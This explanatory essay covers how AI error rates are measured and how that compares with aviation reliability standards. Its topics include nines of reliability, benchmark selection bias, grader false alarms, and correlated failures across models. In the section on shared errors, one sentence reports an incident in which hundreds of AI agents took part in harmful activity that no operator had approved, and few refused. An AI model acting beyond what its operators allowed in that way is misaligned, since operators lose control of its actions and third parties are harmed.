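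In 2024, the FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI. It separates models that are fixed before use from models that keep learning, and it recommends introducing AI step by step. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA and EASA leaders will regularly review their agencies' work on certification and flight deck automation.

The draft standard keeps machine-learning systems out of jobs that would need the two highest levels of assurance, rather than requiring nine nines of reliability from them. This is stricter than a numerical target in one way, because a developer can't use a good test result to get an exception.

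### How many nines AI needs

People who run computer servers describe reliability by its number of nines, so 99.9% is three nines. Many writers want AI to meet a similar standard. This demand is more persuasive if the required reliability rises with the stakes and the number of uses than if it is a single number for every use, which is easy to reject.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which a group of researchers sent to the US standards agency, notes that aircraft systems must meet "specific reliability targets for specific consequence categories" before they enter service, and suggests that similar thresholds should inform decisions to deploy AI. The severity table clearly supports this. The comment overstates the requirement when it says that certification requires "demonstrated reliability", because for software, manufacturers demonstrate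 the quality of the development process.

The table also sets each limit for a specific consequence rather than for errors in general. A hospital chatbot might need two nines for visiting hours and six for lethal drug doses, so no single number of nines fits the whole chatbot. Existing requirements for critical computers differ just as widely. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of 10<sup>-12</sup> failures per hour for a processor on urban trains. They also note that a moderately dependable surgical robot could often reduce risk, because the human work it replaces is quite prone to failure.

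The case about the number of uses starts from simple arithmetic. If a society will tolerate a certain number of serious events a year, then:

highest acceptable probability per use = tolerated events per year ÷ uses per year

ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 900 billion a year. If people would tolerate ten deaths a year from its answers, the limit would be about 10<sup>-11</sup> deaths per message, or eleven nines of reliability. This limit applies only to answers that lead to a death, so the acceptable rate for all errors could be much higher.

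Aviation's numerical limit doesn't follow this formula. It is 10<sup>-9</sup> for a type with 20 aircraft and for one with 10,000, and regulators derived it from work on Concorde, of which only 14 entered airline service. On Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, 10,000 aircraft would fly about a billion hours in 30 years, and a catastrophic condition at its limit would have a 63% chance of happening at least once. But the verbal definition depends on fleet size, because the condition must not be expected to occur during the life of all aircraft of the type. For a very large fleet, this definition is stricter than the numerical limit, and the FAA warns manufacturers not to apply the number without it. Only the verbal definition therefore supports stricter limits for products in wider use.

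There is also a reasonable argument against such limits. A user who asks a chatbot one question gets the same benefit and runs the same risk whether a thousand or a billion other people use it. If the benefit is worth the risk for each of them, more users means more total benefit as well as more total harm. But a developer pays once to fix a fault for every user, so the same money prevents more harm in a popular model. This is a good reason to do more safety work on widely used models, though it doesn't determine how many nines of reliability they need.

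The third step of the Concorde derivation also implies that the more ways a system has to cause a catastrophe, the smaller the share of the risk budget each one can have. An agent that takes 1,000 irreversible actions in a task needs a risk limit per action a hundred times stricter than one that takes ten, if the two tasks are to carry the same total risk.

This budgeting method is more useful for AI than the figure it produced for aircraft. Suppose that a hospital wants an assistant to draft prescriptions and will accept one serious injury per 100,000 prescriptions from its mistakes. Staff identify 20 kinds of dangerous error and give each an equal share, which is one injury per two million prescriptions. One kind is a tenfold overdose. A pharmacist misses one overdose in a hundred, and one missed overdose in ten causes a serious injury. The assistant may then make this error at a rate of:

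5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> ÷ (1/100 × 1/10) = 5 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, or once in 2,000 prescriptions

Without the pharmacist, the limit is once in 200,000. Meeting the same budget therefore requires a little over three nines of reliability with the pharmacist and a little over five without, and the lower requirement is much easier to test.

If a mistake could kill several people, as when the assistant sets the dose for a whole ward, the rule against single points of failure would matter more than either number. That rule would require the hospital to add an independent check, however reliable the assistant was.

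## What a measured AI error rate represents

An airline accident rate is based on a nearly complete count of accidents, whereas an AI error rate is almost always estimated from a sample, because nobody can check every response. OpenAI's 4.8% error rate for GPT-5 Thinking came from ChatGPT traffic, but most published rates come from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test questions that someone chose.

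### The operational profile

Reliability engineers call the mix of inputs that a system meets in actual use, with their frequencies, its *operational profile*. The overall error rate depends on it as much as on the model:

error rate = share of type 1 × error rate on type 1 + share of type 2 × error rate on type 2 + …

This is why a model's error rate rises when its users start giving it more long tasks, even if the model stays the same. The mix can also decide which of two models looks better. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues tested four models, all now old, on two kinds of programming and two kinds of reading comprehension. These are the shares that two of the models got wrong:

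| Task | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Python | 52.9% | 55.3% |
| Data science in Python | 58.0% | 51.7% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| School reading exams | 44.8% | 14.1% |

A user who splits their time between basic Python and yes-or-no questions would see error rates of 31.0% from GPT-4o and 33.5% from Haiku. For a user who does only the other two tasks, the rates would be 51.4% from GPT-4o and 32.9% from Haiku.

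Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built a method, HIP-LLM, that includes the profile in the calculation:

1. An assessor divides tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as data science, and counts how many test tasks the model gets right in each.
2. The method estimates a success rate for each subdomain. If a subdomain has few tests, results from the rest of its domain influence the estimate more, since a model that is poor at one kind of coding is probably poor at another.
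3. It weights these rates by the operational profile to get a rate for each domain and for the whole model.
4. It repeats the calculation for a range of prior beliefs and reports a range of results. For example, an assessor might believe that the model gets 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks right, and give that belief the weight of 30 to 100 earlier observations.

The result can be a failure probability per task or the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. Both assume that each task starts in a fresh session and that the grader never makes a mistake. Long conversations and agents break the first assumption, because an early error can affect everything that follows.

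Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest that developers obtain a profile by collecting logs of real use, sorting the tasks into categories, counting each category and updating the shares as use changes. They had no such logs for their demonstration, so they weighted the tasks by the size of each benchmark, which they say is not suitable for real deployments. Developers of popular chatbots have the logs and could publish an error rate for each category along with its share of traffic. Customers could then replace those shares with the shares from their own use.

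### Benchmarks that select for failure

Benchmark designers have good reasons to ignore the operational profile. A question that every model answers correctly can't show which model is better, so designers remove it. The remaining questions are harder for models than those they get in ordinary use.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a recent example from Google, tests how consistently models succeed at tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The researchers began with social media posts about models' elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would seem absurd to an ordinary person. Each question that went into the benchmark was the basis for a family of four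 similar prompts, making 544 prompts in all.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family of variants counted as correct only if they answered every variant correctly on every try. Their error rate is therefore about 3% per answer or 14% per family.

Both figures apply only to the questions selected for the exam, not to easy questions in general. If only one easy question in 50 would have passed the test for inclusion, and a model got 3% of those wrong and none of the others, its error rate on all easy questions would be 0.06%. Kelly and colleagues wanted to find weaknesses that high scores hide, and the selection is sensible for that purpose. With it they found, for instance, that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

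*Humanity's Last Exam*, a separate benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, used an even stricter selection rule. Its organisers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. This rule largely caused the models' high initial error rates, and according to the University of Sydney (2026), it explains why the first results looked so different from the scores above 90% on other popular tests.

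Small changes to a question can also affect the error rate. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding a red herring to graduate economics problems reduced the average accuracy of 38 models from 55% to 44%. Without the red herring, accuracy on individual problems ranged from 0.3% to 98.7%, so an examiner could have produced almost any error rate by choosing which problems to include.

### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

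Some published rates don't even use all the questions as their denominator. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. It originally had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, which its designers filtered to be difficult for leading models. The models may not search the web, and their instructions say that declining to answer is better than being wrong. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark's *hallucination rate* is then:

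hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Correct answers are missing from the denominator. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, which is useful to know but is not the share of its answers that are wrong. That share follows from the published figures:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
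|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is more than twice Haiku's, but Fable gave wrong answers to about half as many questions. Its figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a later version without the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on this version than on the earlier one, so Fable's lead over the 2025 models is probably larger than the table suggests.

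Journalists can easily misread a rate like this. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. Those figures add up to 142%, so they can't both be shares of the same total. With the correct denominator, the model was wrong on about 40% of the questions.

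### The rule of three

Even a perfectly representative sample can support a very low error rate only if it is large. If a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, independently each time, the chance that it gets through *n* prompts without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

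*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such runs of *n* trials would end without a failure. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*.

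| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without failure, 95% confidence | Trials without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 prompts | 300 | 460 |
| 10<sup>-6</sup> per prompt | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (about 525,000 years) |

A model that answered all 544 prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly would therefore have shown only that its error rate on questions of that kind is below about 0.55%. Comparing this limit with an airline accident rate would make the model look thousands of times worse than flying, even though it made no mistakes. With one failure, ruling out an error rate of 10<sup>-6</sup> takes about 4.7 million prompts, instead of the three million needed with no failures.

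The rule also requires that future inputs have the same distribution as the tested ones and that the tester detect every failure. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes software whose critical function routinely fails in a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. A long record without that combination would not reveal these failures. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

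### Butler and Finelli's argument

Testers cannot come close to showing that software meets aviation's design target of 10<sup>-9</sup>, which regulators derived from past accident rates, by running the software and waiting for it to fail. At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the alternatives in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and found that none solved the problem.

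They first considered plain testing. If a system has a 10<sup>-9</sup> probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

Another option is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing bugs lowered a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. But to meet the target, a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second can fail on no more than about 2.8 × 10<sup>-15</sup> of them. If the program's trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs, because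 nobody could show that the programs fail independently.

Their argument has an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly:

expected test time = time per test × inputs per mission ÷ allowed failure probability

If a system receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 32 years. At one input a day, it falls to about 16 months. Butler and Finelli thought this was little help for flight control, where nobody can slow the inputs down, and warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

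### How far billions of prompts help

Chatbots are closer to this exception than to flight control, and people use them on a far larger scale than Butler and Finelli's 10,000 copies. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. At that rate, it receives three million prompts in less than two minutes and three billion in about 29 hours. If each of its 700 million weekly users spent an hour a week with it, their use would total three billion hours in about a month. The world's airlines would need about 39 years to fly that many hours, assuming two hours per flight.

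Mass use thus provides enough trials for common kinds of prompt, but it does much less to relieve the shortage of graded trials. A person who spends a minute on each response would need about 25 working years to check three million of them. Users check some responses themselves, but they don't notice every mistake, and someone who follows bad tax advice may not find out for years. If users report only one failure in ten, three million prompts without a report rule out a failure rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> but not 10<sup>-6</sup>.

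Updates also limit the gain, because a record applies only to the version that produced it. This matters little for the overall rate, since a model in service for 60 days would receive 150 billion messages, but a great deal for rare and dangerous topics. Questions about drug doses for newborn babies might make up one message in a million, or 150,000 in 60 days. Even if the model answered them all correctly, the developer could claim only a failure rate below one in 50,000 before replacing it and starting again. An assessor could reasonably give a new version some credit for the old one's record, for example through HIP-LLM's prior beliefs, but how much is a matter of judgement.

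The trials are also not fully independent, because every user of a version gets the same model with the same weaknesses. The evidence comes from people already exposed to the risk, whereas aircraft manufacturers have to show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. An AI developer can expose fewer people by releasing a model to a small share of users first. At 1% of ChatGPT's traffic, collecting three million prompts would still take only about three hours.

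### Finding rare failures with fewer prompts

Testers can also reduce the number of prompts they need by choosing them selectively. Random sampling needs about ten million prompts to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 (99.999%, or "five-nines", reliability) with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduced that number by sampling more heavily where failures are most common and then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

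Their method works as follows:

1. Turn a school maths problem into a template, with slots for names and numbers. Each of their nine templates produces about 100,000 problems.
2. Have the model answer each selected problem several times and take the majority answer. The problem counts as a failure if the majority answer is wrong or there is a tie.
3. Start by choosing slot values at random. After each round, choose the values that appeared in failures more often. Repeat this for ten rounds.
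4. Keep choosing some problems at random, so that no part of the template goes untested.
5. Weight each failure by how much the method oversampled it. If a problem was ten times as likely to come up as under random sampling, its failure counts as a tenth.

The last step makes the result an estimate for the whole template, not just its hardest problems. Researchers can't make this correction for a benchmark like *Humanity's First Exam*, because nobody knows how much more often such questions appear in the benchmark than in ordinary use.

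The method works because failures cluster. In a problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue. It calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On one template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures occurred when an area was 35, because it got 35 × 43 wrong.

In most cases, the method needed less than half as many prompts as random sampling for an equally precise estimate. The largest reduction was 156-fold, for Gemini with a majority vote of 16 answers. With a majority vote of four, the same model and template needed only 6% fewer prompts, because more of the failures were random slips that a larger vote would have removed. The method is therefore least useful for a chatbot that answers once, which is how most people use one.

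A measured error rate can separate models that look equally good. On one maths template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 254 problems per million and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 614, although both were more than 99.9% accurate. For pairs of model and template with no failures in a million draws, Kim and colleagues give an upper limit of 5.3 failures per million at 99% confidence, which corresponds to more than 99.999% accuracy. But the draws reuse stored answers to about 100,000 problems, so they are weaker evidence than a million new trials. The results also apply only to small models on narrow maths templates, where a program can compute every correct answer.

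It is easy to quote a precise error rate without saying which queries it applies to, as Kim and colleagues themselves do when they convert a 0.0559% violation rate on OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks to more than 500 failures per million queries. That figure is right for queries like those in the benchmarks. If the benchmarks consist mainly of prompts meant to provoke violations, the rate for ordinary queries would be much lower.

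### Asking the same question a hundred times

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse a dangerous request on one attempt and comply on the next. A benchmark that runs each prompt only once or a few times can miss such failures. If a model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, it has an 86% chance of passing all of three tries but less than a 1% chance of passing all of a hundred.

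Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrowed an idea from electronics, where engineers expose parts to heat and vibration to make them fail sooner. The procedure had four steps:

1. Select 90 prompts, five from each of 18 categories of risk, such as fraud and weapons.
2. Put each prompt to a model three times, as an ordinary benchmark might, and score the responses.
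3. Put the same prompts to the model 100 times each, for 9,000 responses, and have GPT-4o mini label each response.
4. Divide the failures by the responses, and repeat the test at higher *temperatures*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random.

Two of the four models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, had similar scores on the short test, 0.978 and 0.989. On the long test, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that the short test hid this difference.

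Repetition can't fully explain the difference, because more samples make an average more precise but don't change its expected value. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because the short test gave half marks to responses that neither refused nor directly helped. With half marks on the long test too, Gemma would have scored about 0.88 and GPT-OSS 0.92, still well below their short-test scores. Something else must also have differed, perhaps how the grader applied its rules.

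The definition of failure also changes the comparison:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also responses without an explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Almost three-quarters of Gemma's failures were responses without an explicit refusal. The grader had instructions to fail these even if they were safe and ethical, so a sensible answer that redirected the user could count as a failure. Broadwater checked 100 of the 72,620 graded responses by hand.

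Temperature was a poor equivalent of heat, since raising it hardly changed the failure rates of three models and lowered GPT-OSS's from about 8% to 3%. Repeating a prompt is more useful because it shows whether a model fails on it always or only sometimes. A developer can find a consistent failure in a single try but needs many tries to find an intermittent one.

### When the grader makes more errors than the model

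All these methods need a person or a program to decide which responses are wrong. If errors are rare enough, most of the responses that even a very good grader flags as wrong will be correct.

Consider a model that makes one error in 100,000 responses, and a grader that catches every error but also wrongly flags one correct response in 1,000. Among ten million responses:

- the grader correctly flags 100 errors
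- it wrongly flags about 10,000 correct responses

About 99% of the flagged responses are correct, so the measured error rate, about 101 in 100,000, is roughly a hundred times the true rate. A developer who published the measured rate would make a model that is 99.999% reliable look less than 99.9% reliable.

Kucharski makes the same point in *Small hallucinations, big problems* about using language models to search news reports for rare events. If an event has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring on a given day and the model is wrong 1% of the time, about ten of every eleven alerts are false.

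In principle, an analyst can subtract the false alarms:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

This works only if the analyst knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. In the example, the false-alarm rate is 100 in 100,000 and the true error rate is 1 in 100,000. Misjudging the false-alarm rate by 1% would therefore shift the estimated error rate by as much as the true rate itself. For a model with an error rate of 4.8%, the same grader's false alarms would barely affect the estimate, since only about one flag in 50 would be false.

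A second check helps more. If another grader with the same false-alarm rate reviews the 10,100 flagged responses and makes its mistakes independently, the 100 real errors and about ten false alarms will remain. People could also do this review, since 10,100 responses are far fewer than ten million. But reviewers who see about 100 false alarms for each real error may start to dismiss every flag.

Human graders are not a perfect standard either. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews several studies of examiners. In one, of British clinical examinations for doctors, the strictness of the examiner alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. In another, 28 graders of computing work hardly agreed with each other despite sharing a rubric. Such grading involves more judgement than checking a date or a dose. But where people disagree about several responses in a hundred, an error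 rate of one in 100,000 has no clear meaning. Very low rates can be measured mainly where a program can check the answer, as in Kim and colleagues' maths problems.

### Accident records and AI incident databases

Airline accidents rarely go uncounted, because a destroyed aircraft or an injured passenger is hard to overlook, and investigators, insurers and regulators all have reasons to record it. Crew errors are much easier to miss, so airlines put observers in the cockpit to count them.

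AI has no equally complete record of harm. Public databases of AI incidents collect known cases, often from news stories, and help show what can go wrong. They don't count how often people used the systems without an incident, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. If the number of incidents doubles in a year while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third, though the higher count makes AI look more dangerous. The count also rises when journalists become more interested in AI, and it leaves out harm that nobody connects to a chatbot's answer.

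A single organisation can measure its error rate better because it knows how often it used the system. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a university course in which an AI examiner questioned 247 students about their programs and graded them without a person in the room. Students could appeal to teaching assistants, who read the transcript and the code. Students filed 23 appeals across 461 graded results (5%), and 13 of those appeals came from one recurring error, which the staff corrected for every affected student.

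Even this 5% is a rate of appeals, not errors. Some students may have appealed against a fair grade, and students whose grades were too high had no reason to appeal. The staff could have estimated the unreported errors by regrading a random sample of all 461 results.

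## Independent and shared errors

One recurring error caused 13 of the 23 appeals against the AI examiner. Two systems with the same average error rate can have very different risks, because errors that occur together can harm more people at once.

### The same average with a different spread

Suppose that a million people each use an AI system once, and each has a 0.1% chance of encountering a harmful error. The expected number of errors is 1,000. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that average, is:

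√(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32

The total will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100.

Now suppose that all the errors come from a single fault, which has a 0.1% chance of being in the system and affects every user if it is. The mean is still 1,000, but the total is either zero or a million, and the standard deviation is:

1,000,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 31,600

If harm were proportional to the number of errors, the two systems would be equally bad on average. But a health service that can treat 2,000 victims would always cope with the first system's errors, while the second system would occasionally leave 998,000 people without treatment. The second system would also make no errors 999 times out of 1,000. After a million uses without an error, its users could be confident that this version lacked the fault but would know little about the next version.

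Most systems fall between these extremes. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two users' errors, *n* the number of users and *p* the error probability, then:

standard deviation = √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

| Correlation between users' errors | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 3,200 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 31,600 |

With a million users, a correlation of 0.001 makes the standard deviation as large as the mean. In a trial with 100 users, the same correlation would raise the standard deviation by about 5%, too small an increase to notice.

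A general chatbot's errors are probably close to independent for most of its traffic, because people ask it different questions and it chooses its words partly at random. Its errors are more likely to be shared when many people ask the same thing, such as the deadline for a new tax. Shared errors are more likely still in systems that do one job for everyone, such as a model that screens applicants for many employers, or a coding assistant that writes the same security hole into thousands of programs. Groups of agents running on one model can also fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites the 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents took part in harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

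### Common-cause failure and the Boeing 737 MAX

A *common-cause failure* is a set of failures that share one cause and so are not independent. It is the main threat to any safety calculation that multiplies small probabilities. The FAA's example multiplies the failure probabilities of a main system and its backup to get a one-in-a-billion chance of losing both. If 1% of the main system's failures also disabled the backup, that chance would rise to about 11 in a billion.

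All Boeing 737 MAX aircraft shared a design fault. MCAS, the function that pushed the nose down, relied on a single sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air, although each aircraft had two. The fault had no effect until an aircraft's own sensor gave a false reading, so the aircraft did not all fail on the same day. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft that crashed in October 2018 was a refurbished part with an error of 21 degrees.

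This made the first crash easy to mistake for an isolated event. Nine days after it, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure if the nose moved by itself, and it then told Boeing to address the flight control software (FAA, 2020). But in a briefing to Congress in February 2019, the FAA's head of aviation safety called the crash a "one off" and blamed poor piloting, according to the House Transportation Committee. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, when satellite data and wreckage pointed to a link between the crashes.

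The revised procedure left the shared fault in place and relied on pilots to recognize and correct its effects. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Investigators found the fault by comparing the two flights. They could not have found it from the industry's accident rate, because two more crashes hardly change an annual count of about 50 accidents.

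The aircraft was grounded for 20 months. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and to leave the pilots enough control to overrule it. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) reports that a board of experts who were not involved in the original certification reviewed the changes before the FAA lifted the grounding order.

### Grounding a language model

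A developer that runs a model on its own servers can do something similar much faster, by switching every user back to an earlier version or blocking one kind of request while it looks for the fault. Blocking is closer to the FAA's revised procedure than to a grounding, since the fault remains and users may find another way to trigger it. If the developer has published the model's files, it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

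A shared fault may be harder to find than to remove. The FAA had flight data from both crashes, while a model's developer has records of conversations but usually not of what people did afterwards. If a model gives the same wrong dose in ten hospitals, each hospital may treat it as an isolated error. Hospitals would need to report such cases to someone able to compare them and authorized to withdraw the model.

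Withdrawing a model also does harm if people depend on it. Airlines could use other types of aircraft, and a hospital could similarly keep a second model ready. An earlier version from the same developer may well share the fault, so a model from another company seems safer, but only if different models make different mistakes.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this question long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority answer will almost never be wrong.

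In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the task. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million test cases.

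The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Using versions from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since the common faults examined first all involved versions from both.

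Some of the mistakes were easy to make and hard to notice. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not in rounded arithmetic. Others checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing removes the more obvious faults, so those that remain may be mainly the ones that many people make.

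Knight and Leveson also warned against drawing broad conclusions from one small program, and said that the result did not make N-version programming useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Five agent systems running 23 models wrote the program in three languages, and 48 versions passed the first 200 tests. In the million-case test, two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the versions failed independently.

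Majority voting still cut failures by about two-thirds, from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. If the versions had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed only about 0.3 times, a reduction of more than 99.9%.

The published counts are consistent with a cluster of 18 versions that all failed on the same 419 cases. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

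Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested more problems but older and smaller models. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Asking the model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted number, for which engineers most want a backup.

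### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Outside programming, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of hundreds of models. They took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and looked at cases where two models were both wrong:

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
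| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Pairs chose the same wrong answer | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if they chose at random among the wrong answers | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. A second model may therefore catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, even though there are fewer of them. Kim and colleagues found that shared errors also lead a model used as a judge to overrate weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

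Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Not all of these rejections were mistakes, because 20 firms with the same perfect ranking would have rejected the same 75% of applicants. The simulation therefore measures how much the models agree, and only some of that agreement is shared error.

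Random guessing is also a weak baseline for the leaderboard results, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same leaderboards with a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question and answer choice. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of AI models it became slightly negative.

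Differences in question difficulty can make two models fail together more often than their individual error rates suggest. Suppose two models get every easy question right and 20% of hard questions wrong, and half of the questions are hard. Each model is wrong 10% of the time, so an analyst who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 1% of questions. Both are wrong on 2%, even if the models share no flaws.

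But a question may count as hard only because all the models share a flaw. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors hardly seemed correlated, because any question they all got wrong looked difficult. The correlation appeared once the data included other companies' models. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell whether the errors shared across this larger set come from hard questions or from a shared flaw.

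The reason two models make the same error matters to a developer who wants to know what to fix. It matters much less to a hospital that uses one model to check another, because the patient is harmed either way if both are wrong. Knight and Leveson similarly said of their programs that if the versions fail on the same input, the reason doesn't matter to someone operating the system.

### How many independent opinions a group of models is worth

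The formula for the spread of errors also shows how much a group gains from its size. When *n* forecasters have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging their forecasts reduces error only as much as this number of independent forecasters would:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of separate runs of the same model. At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In a simulated betting market, ten agents running one model were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

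Using different companies' models may not make errors much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on forecasts of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. This probably overstates how much they share, because Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the actual outcome. On this measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though the only fault they shared would be a lack of knowledge.

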